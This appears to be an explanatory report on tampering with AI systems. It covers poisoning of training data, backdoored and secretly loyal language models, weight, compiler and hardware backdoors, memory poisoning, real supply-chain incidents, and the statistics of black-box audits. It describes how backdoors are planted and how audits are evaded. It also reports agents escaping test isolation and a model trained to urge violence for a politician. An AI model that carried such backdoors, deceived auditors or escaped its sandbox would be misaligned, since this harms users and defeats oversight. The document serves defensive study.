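Outsiders have an easier way in when the model learns from the public web. Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, much of it from websites. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone can publish a web page, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant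 Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Earlier researchers had measured the poison as a share of the training data, typically 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more text.

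Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To measure it, they added the phrase to 300 test prompts and calculated how much less predictable the models' output became.

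The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the hidden behaviour was switching from English to German. The same was true when the researchers poisoned post-training data so that a model would obey harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean post-training data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

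It is easy to read too much into the figure of 250 documents. A model that produces gibberish on cue is a nuisance, but it is no use to an attacker who wants biased loan decisions or insecure code. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. When they continued pretraining the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded.

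There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from this text a way for users to get round its safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that some backdoors survived safety training, more often in larger models. However, Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team had not planted these backdoors during pretraining.

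*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted by corrupting 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%). The attack succeeded on over 90% of prompts with the trigger. But the next stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled the backdoor when those pairs were clean.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text. Three stages of clean post-training then turned their models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did this at least once in 32 attempts at the same task.

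When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of tasks for the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, and on 13.1% for the smallest, which had 600 million. The trigger in those tests was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, so a user at that company might type it without any help from the attacker. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of tasks for the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. The most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, which makes them hard to filter out of the data.

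The results may differ because the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning* concerned refusals, which the later training corrected, whereas clean training in computer use need not involve the command that Hu and colleagues planted. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that 250 documents would be too few for a useful attack. When they cut the poison to about 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rare-string attack worked on only 1.4% of tasks, in a single training run. That rate might still be enough for an attacker who reaches thousands of computers. The attack also succeeded more often on larger models, and theirs were tiny by commercial standards, so commercial models could be more vulnerable. However, they planted only a fixed command, so their work doesn't show whether an attacker could plant a behaviour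 that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program the agent edits.

### Secret loyalties

A person who plants a backdoor decides in advance what the model will do and when, whereas a person who plants a secret loyalty chooses whose interests the model should serve and leaves it to work out how and when to serve them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the beneficiary the principal, who might be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. The loan model is too simple to have a secret loyalty, since it can only output a score. Suppose, though, that the bank also uses a language model to write reports on business borrowers. If that model were secretly loyal to one of the contractor's other clients, it might play down the client's debts in one report and dwell on a competitor's lawsuit in another. No fixed phrase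 would trigger this behaviour, and each report might look like a reasonable judgement.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes loyalties that need a password from those that operate all the time. Loyalties that need a password are an intermediate case. The password works like a trigger, but once someone has entered it, the model pursues a goal and can choose among many actions.

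Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built an intermediate case by training three sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors who could only question the models rarely discovered it.

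The training file held about 60,000 conversations, many of them counterexamples in which the model refuses. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger taught one of the models a plain backdoor, a set phrase that produces a set reply. It worked every time after 896 examples, but soon after that point it was also triggered by 21% of inputs without the phrase, and it took about 16,000 examples to bring that rate down to 1%. This suggests that loyalties take more data than a plain backdoor, though the gap is smaller than the 896 examples alone would imply.

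More poisoned data also gives a defender more to find. Lamerton and Roger asked another language model to rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. Even when only about 3% of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations that got the top rating was a poisoned one. The test was small, and a cleverer attacker might get past such a monitor. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called *Phantom Transfer*, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

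The concern is mostly about what more capable systems could do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a chief executive who has replaced most employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation makes its successors loyal too, until secretly loyal systems run military equipment and can stage a coup. No other human needs to know. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Public scrutiny can address an AI system's loyalty only if the public knows about it.

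*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions that must hold for a secretly loyal model to cause catastrophic harm: the training must produce the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and in the right position, to act on it. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that the models of the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but that this could change soon. Forethought guessed in January 2026 that audits from the outside could probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's results from that May suggest this was too optimistic for narrow loyalties, but their models were trained to respond to one kind of situation and did not plan over months on someone's behalf.

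Training may also produce a broader loyalty than the attacker intended. An attacker who wants a model to favour one dictator might get a model that favours dictators in general, which users would notice. Lamerton and Roger saw a mild form of this when they left out the counterexamples. The loyal behaviour then appeared in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones similar to the intended beneficiary, although they think the automatic grader overcounted and the true figure was closer to 13%. Adding the counterexamples nearly eliminated the problem, so it seems to create extra work for the attacker rather than prevent the attack. The attacker's task is also easier when the principal is well known, because a large language model already contains information about who that principal is and what they want, so training only has to add the disposition to help.

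*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an attacker who inserts a secret loyalty partway through training must also make the model resist later changes to its values, or the developer may remove the loyalty by accident. Inserting it at the end would avoid this, but developers keep updating their models after release. The essay also argues that a defender has an easier task than someone looking for goals that a model picked up by accident. The list of people the model might plausibly be loyal to is short, perhaps 25 people of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training. One attacker is also unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so a government could use rival models to check each other's work. This check fails if one company pulls far ahead of the rest, which the essay rates as more likely than not.

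However, an attacker may not need to poison any training data. Forethought suspects that AI companies cannot reliably stop someone from replacing a model already in use. If so, the easiest route is probably to train a disloyal copy separately and swap it in after the original has passed its audit.

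## How can a model or its software be altered after training?

Even if the contractor delivers a sound loan model, the bank can end up running a rigged one. Before using the model, the bank downloads a file, opens it with software that strangers wrote, converts it for its own machines and chooses the settings. Someone could tamper with the system at any of these steps, and the contractor's tests would not reveal it because they were run before delivery.

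### Code packed in the file

A model file should hold only numbers and a description of how they fit together. But many developers save models with pickle, a file format for the programming language Python that can also store instructions. Python runs these when it opens the file, before anyone uses the model. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes how attackers use this to steal data or take over a computer, and reports that one platform scanned such a file without detecting the malicious code.

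Malware scanners can look for code of this kind. In a post on detecting backdoored language models, Microsoft (2026) recommends them as a first line of defence, but treats a backdoor in the weights as a separate problem, because the model has learned the behaviour and the file contains no malicious code. Safer file formats also leave this problem unsolved. A safetensors file holds only data, so opening it can't start a program, but the weights it stores can still be rigged.

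### Edited weights

An attacker can give a model a backdoor without retraining it. In a laboratory at Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026, *Lazare, veni foras*) did this by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a network. They chose dormant neurons, which hardly ever affect the output, and rewrote them to keep doing almost nothing until a trigger appeared. The neurons then forced the model to write a command, at roughly one token per neuron.

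The Lazarus method was designed for agents, which run commands. A command of a few tokens can download and run a longer program, so the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026, which suggests that an attacker may not need much expertise.

Microsoft researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one model's final layer. The model then produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of those that didn't. On two larger models, the success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5%, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). The command in these tests only printed a harmless marker, and the researchers did not measure how often a complete attack would succeed.

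Ordinary tests would probably miss the edit. In a test of agents' skills, a clean version of one of the larger models completed 41 of 88 tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. With one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be due to chance. A buyer who had never seen the clean version would also have nothing to compare the score with.

Comparing the weights with the original would reveal a Lazarus edit, because Lazarus changes a few weights by a lot, whereas honest retraining changes a great many slightly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison. The comparison doesn't help if the contractor made the edit before releasing the model.

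Evidence of tampering is weaker without the original model for comparison. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models, but also 3 of 31 clean ones. If ten of a site's 10,000 models were edited, those rates would produce about nine correct alarms and 967 false ones. All the edited models in the test came from applying Lazarus to the same three originals, so the detector might do worse on a different kind of edit.

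The researchers also asked two AI systems to inspect each model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but reached no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models, but it also cleared 41% of the edited ones. The two systems detected many of the edits but far from all, although Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by the most advanced agents.

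In 2023, as a demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited a language model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Zeng and colleagues note that the model performed normally on standard tests.

Two days after publishing Lazarus, Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A malware scan of the weights would miss this too. Comparing the weights with the original would probably help less than it would against Lazarus, because a backdoor added by further training can be spread across many weights, just as the effects of honest training are. The bank would have a better chance of catching the attack by logging the agent's commands and having a person approve the risky ones,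 since this doesn't depend on finding the backdoor first.

### Libraries

To run a model, the bank needs software libraries, which in turn rely on other libraries, and an attacker could get in through any of them. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, found that transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, relies on 305 packages, while requests, a common library for fetching web pages, relies on 14.

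Python adds to the risk because all the packages in a running program share the same memory. Gao and colleagues give a harmless example in which one package changes the value of pi to 3 for every other part of the program. An attacker could use the same access to weaken a model or switch off its defences.

The weights file would stay the same, so checking its hash would not reveal the tampering. Security software would probably miss it too, because it watches for suspicious network traffic and requests to the operating system, and this kind of tampering needs neither. A reviewer who understands machine learning could find the change in the package's source code, if the attacker published the source. The bank could also run the same weights on a separately assembled set of libraries and compare the answers, but this works only if the tampering affects some of its test cases.

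### Compilers

Before deploying a model, engineers often use a compiler to turn it into a fast program for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered a widely used compiler so that it added a backdoor to the model during compilation, much as Thompson's attack did to the Unix login program. In one demonstration, a model that normally flagged threatening messages failed to flag one because the word "and" appeared in it at particular intervals. The pattern was one of 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) possibilities and does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The backdoor worked every time and changed no other answers.

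The backdoor is in the compiled program, not in the training data, the weights or the model's structure, so an expert who inspected those would find nothing. Clifford and colleagues consider it impractical to find in the compiled program without knowing exactly what to look for. Black-box tests would reveal it only if an input happened to contain the pattern, and a signature on the compiled program would show only who signed it.

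Reading the compiler's source line by line could reveal the backdoor, if the bank can get the source and knows that its copy of the compiler matches it. Wheeler's double-compiling test can show whether they match. Clifford and colleagues also suggest running each input twice, once with a little random noise to disrupt the trigger, and comparing the answers. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. Schneier (2022), in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, quotes one of the researchers, Ross Anderson, who concluded more broadly that "you need to assure the provenance of the whole chain".

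Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Compilers rearrange sums to save time, and Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built models that exploit the resulting differences. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation with an official, unmodified compiler, the trigger worked every time, although the compiled and uncompiled versions still agreed on all the ordinary inputs tested.

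Someone who inspects only the model the contractor supplies will therefore miss this backdoor. The bank could catch it by running the original and compiled versions side by side on real applications, since their outputs differ when the trigger appears. Clifford and colleagues cite a similar attack in which the backdoor stays inactive until the user shrinks the model by storing its weights less precisely.

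Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for triggers that nobody had planted and found them in 31. These triggers appear to arise accidentally from rounding, and the researchers did not show that anyone had exploited them.

### Hardware

Chips also differ in the order in which they add numbers, which can change how the result is rounded. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1, but one Nvidia chip returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905. Such gaps almost never matter, but the researchers altered image-recognition models so that one chosen picture lay almost exactly on the line between two answers, and the model's answer then depended on the rounding.

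The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time on almost every pair of set-ups, and the altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. But the attacker has to choose the pictures in advance, and the attack became ineffective with more than four pictures. The equivalent in the loan model would be fixing the result for one applicant whose details the attacker already knows.

If the bank investigated that decision on a different chip, it might get the correct answer and conclude that nothing was wrong. Checking the file's hash wouldn't help, because both machines have the same file. Running the same application on both chips would expose the difference. The bank could also remove most such backdoors without finding them, since at most 6% still worked after a single step of further training on clean data.

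*Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, demonstrates a similar effect in a language model. CertiK typed the greeting "hello Mr Andersen" into a coding agent. The agent opened the calculator when the model ran on a Mac but only replied politely when it ran on an Nvidia chip, even though the weight files had identical hashes. The team had trained the model to exploit the fact that the Mac rounded certain extremely small numbers to zero and the Nvidia chip did not. CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware that will run it.

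An attacker can also alter the weights after a computer has loaded them into memory. Möller and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a single bit in memory was enough to plant a backdoor. A hash of the stored file would not reveal this, because the file never changes, so the bank would have to check the copy in memory.

### Settings and instructions

A system's operator can change its results without altering the weights or the software, for example by changing the loan model's cut-off score or a chatbot's system prompt. Somebody altered Grok's system prompt in May 2025. Many assistants also keep notes about the user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes "memory poisoning", in which an outsider plants an instruction in these notes, for instance through a link the user clicks. The assistant then treats the instruction as the user's own preference.

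If this happened to the assistant that writes the bank's reports on business borrowers, it might start recommending a particular supplier. Tests on a fresh copy would find nothing wrong, because it would have no notes. But prompts and notes, unlike weights, are ordinary text that a person can read. To check them, the bank needs the provider to show it everything the model receives along with a question.

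### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Real attackers have mostly used ordinary malware. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that carried harmful code. At least one gave an outsider remote control of the computer that opened it, though its uploader may have been a researcher. A year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed because their files were damaged. Python still ran the harmful code in them.

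Attackers have also targeted machine-learning libraries. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package under the same name as one used by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. For five days, people who installed those versions on Linux could receive the malicious package, which copied files and login keys from their computers. In December 2024 attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to several releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. A user noticed that the published package contained code missing from its public source, the kind of mismatch that reproducible builds are meant to expose.

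Several cases from 2026 involved the tools that AI developers use. In June, attackers planted code in Microsoft's open-source projects to steal passwords and keys from AI developers. Antipov (2026), in *73 репозитория за 105 секунд. Хакеры дважды взломали проекты Microsoft*, gives the scale as 73 code repositories in 105 seconds. One of the projects had already been hacked in May. The Context's *Microsoft's Open Source Tools Were Poisoned to Steal AI Developers' Credentials* (2026) raises the possibility that Microsoft had not fully removed the intruders.

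*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) describes attackers breaking in through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different language models, to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) covers a fake add-on for programmers that Microsoft analysed in October. The "backdoor" in the title is a hidden way for attackers to log in to the computer and does not involve a model's weights.

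One attacker tried to turn an AI system against its users by changing its instructions. In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its coding assistant, Q, containing an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. An outsider had slipped the instruction into the public source code. Programmers had installed the Q extension more than 950,000 times. Amazon learned of the change from security researchers, and said that the instruction had failed to run because of an error and that no customers were harmed.

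An intruder who could replace files on a model-sharing site could reach everyone who downloads them. According to OpenAI, its agents escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, one such site. Zeng and colleagues cite this as a serious incident but don't mention any altered models.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a learned backdoor caused harm in a deployed system. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. The DeepSeek R1 case may come closest, but the evidence cited for it is the account that Pliny the Liberator co-wrote.

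Attackers may have had no need for learned backdoors, since stolen passwords are easier to get and quicker to sell. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there have been none, because victims, as Banerjee points out, are reluctant to publicise sabotage. Stolen keys and cryptocurrency miners also leave traces that security staff know how to look for, whereas a loan approved through a backdoor would look to the bank like any other bad loan.

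## Can tests from the outside reveal the tampering?

The bank has black-box access to its loan model, so it can send in made-up applications and study the answers. Whether this reveals tampering depends mostly on how often the altered behaviour appears. A preference that affects every applicant from one district shows up within a few thousand tests, but a well-chosen trigger could go unnoticed through many millions.

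### Measuring favouritism

Suppose the model approves 60% of applicants from one district and 55% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Even a fair model would give slightly different rates in two samples, so the bank needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be chance. A common rule accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the true rates are equal (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of an alarm when the gap is real (the power). The number of applicants the bank needs from each district is then roughly

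n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square brackets hold the chance variation in the two approval rates. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.55,

n = 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530.

That makes 3,060 applications in all, which is little work for software that answers in a fraction of a second. Smaller gaps take many more applications to detect. To tell 60% from 59%, the bank would need about 38,000 applicants per district.

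The bank may not know which district to suspect. If it makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level, a fair model will set off at least one false alarm about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testing each at the 0.25% level brings that risk back to about 5%, but raises the number of applicants needed to about 2,900 per district. So when the favouritism is broad, a bank that doesn't know where to look needs only modestly more applicants per district.

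A gap still doesn't prove that anybody intended it. Real applicants from one district may earn less. The bank can rule this out by submitting the same application twice with only the address changed. If the answers differ, the model is using the address, but the cause could be an honest mistake in the training data.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions, and note that much of US law considers intent when assigning blame. They propose treating an audit as a statistical test, partly because it resembles legal procedure. The starting assumption, for instance that the model is fair, works like a legal presumption, and anyone who wants to overturn it must produce the evidence. A statistically significant result against that assumption could then justify demanding the developer's records, which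 might show intent.

### Searching for a trigger

Let p be the probability that one random test application contains the trigger. A single test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one test hits the trigger is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The backdoor that approves any loan for exactly €19,317 is easy to find by this standard. If the bank lends whole-euro sums across a range of €50,000, it can try every sum on an applicant the model should refuse. But the contractor could make the trigger depend on income as well. If the trigger requires one exact sum out of 50,000 and one exact income out of 20,000, a random application has a one-in-a-billion chance of setting it off.

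At that rate, a million tests find the trigger with a probability of about 0.001, or once in a thousand tries. For a 95% chance of finding it, the bank needs (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

or about three billion tests. The contractor may also limit how many applications the bank can send. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that such limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. At 10,000 applications a day, the bank could finish the test for favouritism in a morning, but the search for the trigger would take more than 800 years.

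These calculations assume the bank tests at random. An auditor with a good idea of what to look for needs far fewer tests, and conversation with a language model might also reveal the tampering. Experiments are needed to determine how much this helps.

### A test of auditing methods

Lamerton and Roger ran such an experiment on their secretly loyal language models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights and favoured one politician when a user held extreme views. They tried five question-based techniques:

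- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the start of its reply, so that it would continue with a confession;
- doing the same in a supposedly private scratchpad;
- dropping the chat format and letting the model continue a piece of text;
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

For each technique, the researchers wrote ten prompts and ran each one three times. This gave 30 answers per technique, or 150 for each model at each of five levels of knowledge. An automatic grader flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers checked every flag by hand. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty.

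| What the auditor knew | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. As 2, plus the situation that sets off the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. As 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. All of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The true rate could still be about 2% if 150 answers turn up nothing, by the same 3/n rule. The third level is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing what triggers the loyalty didn't help an auditor who didn't know whom it served. Lamerton and Roger don't count the fifth level as a realistic audit, because the auditor already has the answer.

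The same techniques produced no false alarms on clean models, but only because of manual checking. Across all the models in the study, the automatic grader flagged 106 answers, 35 of them wrongly. Language models often invent a secret loyalty when asked leading questions about one.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, and ran 20 audits per model at each level. At the first four levels, Petri's scores were similar for loyal and clean models. At the fifth level, the researchers themselves judged that the loyal behaviour appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the small, middle and large models. But the smallest clean model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than the loyal model of the same size. An auditor who looked only at the loyal model could have correctly concluded that it was loyal, but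 from answers that a clean model also gives.

Comparing politicians is more informative. The researchers told the auditor everything, and also tried substituting other names for the true one. The middle model revealed a loyalty in 18% of answers about the right politician and in 4% to 8% of answers about four others. This is the favouritism test again, with only 50 answers per politician. Distinguishing 18% from 8% with 80% power takes about 175 answers for each.

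An auditor without inside knowledge would have to repeat the comparison for every plausible politician and situation. Testing 25 politicians in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 politicians the same way would take 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical even for a moderately broad list.

The low detection rates may partly reflect how the researchers built the models. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set. A more skilled attacker could make it appear more reliably, but that might also make it easier to trigger in an audit.

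Screening the training data with another language model worked better. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the model gave seven conversations its top rating for suspicion, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, it gave five conversations that rating, and three were poisoned. Two harmless conversations got the top rating at both levels and at about 3%, so a clean dataset would probably raise a few flags too. Reading the flagged conversations is a small job for a person, but the screening requires access to the training data, which black-box testers don't have.

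### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than outside tests. Its central point extends the problem of finding a hidden trigger to faults in general. A system can receive far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so without further assumptions a finite number of queries can show that a fault exists but never that there is none. The results also depend on what the auditor thinks to ask. A developer who knows the questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.

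When a black-box test does find a fault, the tester learns little about the cause. If the loan model refuses an applicant who left the income field blank, the bank can't tell whether the weights or the surrounding software produced the refusal. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have both white-box access and what they call "outside-the-box" access, meaning the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results. These records can help establish intent, since they may show why a developer made a choice or what it did after its own staff found a problem. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may give regulators and the public false confidence and spare the developer closer scrutiny.

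Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could analyse a model through a remote interface without being able to copy its weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already employs more than 300 on-site inspectors. Auditors of AI systems could also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make a remote interface both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit.

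Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, though they agree it isn't always enough. This kind of access requires a developer to reveal the least about how its product works. An auditor can run the same test on every contractor's loan model and easily repeat it after each update, even if the contractor has changed the design. The test also gives evidence about the actual model, while training data or a training method is less conclusive because either can produce many different models.

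The two sides differ less than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests, since both would give auditors more than black-box access for some questions. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because audits tailored to each system would be hard to carry out on a large scale. Their argument is strong for a bank that wants to compare approval rates, but a one-in-a-billion trigger is still just as hard to find.

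Black-box tests can also do better than Lamerton and Roger's results suggest. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would usually not admit to. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58% when a second AI system wrote many varied texts for the model to continue. Tools that read the models' internals did worse than that.

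One of the hidden behaviours resembled a backdoor: the model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at the AI company Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the hidden behaviour. It succeeded with this method in 15 of 16 investigations of one such model and 14 of 16 of another. Much the same technique failed for Lamerton and Roger until they supplied the politician's name, so it evidently doesn't work on every model.

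Several of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversation, so they are closer to the 60%-against-55% case than to a rare trigger. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. Even so, the success rate on the hardest group of models to audit averaged only about 22% across the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained those models on examples of the hidden behaviour and then penalised them for confessing, both of which a malicious designer could also do.

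*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers still decide how much access outside auditors get to the most advanced systems and often let them only send queries, although government institutes in the United States and Britain have had deeper access to some models before release.

### Testing the system that customers use

Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of black-box audits when they say the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This holds only if the system behaves the same way for the auditor as it does for customers. A system that can recognise a test can behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did.

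The provider can also interfere with the test itself. According to a Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library. It ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they turned up, so the regulators saw fewer scam adverts than they would have found with other search terms.

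A provider can pass an audit by falsifying very few answers. Godinot and colleagues show that reducing a gap in approval rates by d requires changing at least d × n answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in the test. With two groups of 200, hiding one percentage point takes two changed answers out of 400. In the bank's test of 3,060 applications, the contractor could make the five-point gap statistically insignificant by changing about two dozen refusals to approvals.

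One defence is to hide from the provider which questions count. Godinot and colleagues propose a scheme in which the provider first answers a much larger set of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves some of those answers with a cryptographic method that conceals which ones it took. Since the provider can't tell which answers matter, it has to falsify more of them to be confident of passing. The auditor also includes a few questions whose answers it already knows, for instance because it asked the public service the same questions as an ordinary customer. If the provider's answer in the audit is different, the auditor has caught it cheating.

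In simulated audits, including one on credit-card defaults, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheat. When the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, the chance stayed very low even with 50 planted questions. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the calculation uses a number of false answers that would be enough to pass the audit, but a provider might pass with fewer.

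An auditor can also compare the answers with its own private expectations. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a provider that makes its answers look fair while changing as few as possible. If the provider doesn't know what the auditor expects, it may choose altered answers that the auditor finds implausible. These defences assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers what happens when an auditor sides with the provider.

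A simpler approach is to test without notice. The bank could mix invented applications with real ones, send them through the usual channel and spread them over several weeks. Researchers who study online platforms similarly use software that poses as ordinary users. The invented applicants must be realistic, because the contractor sees every application and could look for signs of a test, as Uber did with Greyball.

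US regulators adopted a version of this for cars in September 2015, the month Volkswagen admitted cheating. In the letter *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) told manufacturers to expect tests beyond the standard ones, under conditions a car might meet in normal use, but did not say what those conditions would be. Bunker also reminded them that they had to supply production vehicles on request, which makes it harder to pass with a specially prepared car.

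For language models, the most realistic test questions come from real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations, removing the last reply and having a new model replace it. When asked to tell tests from real use, one model classed as tests 5.1% of these replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. Across several models, half of OpenAI's estimates of how often a fault would appear after release were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate.

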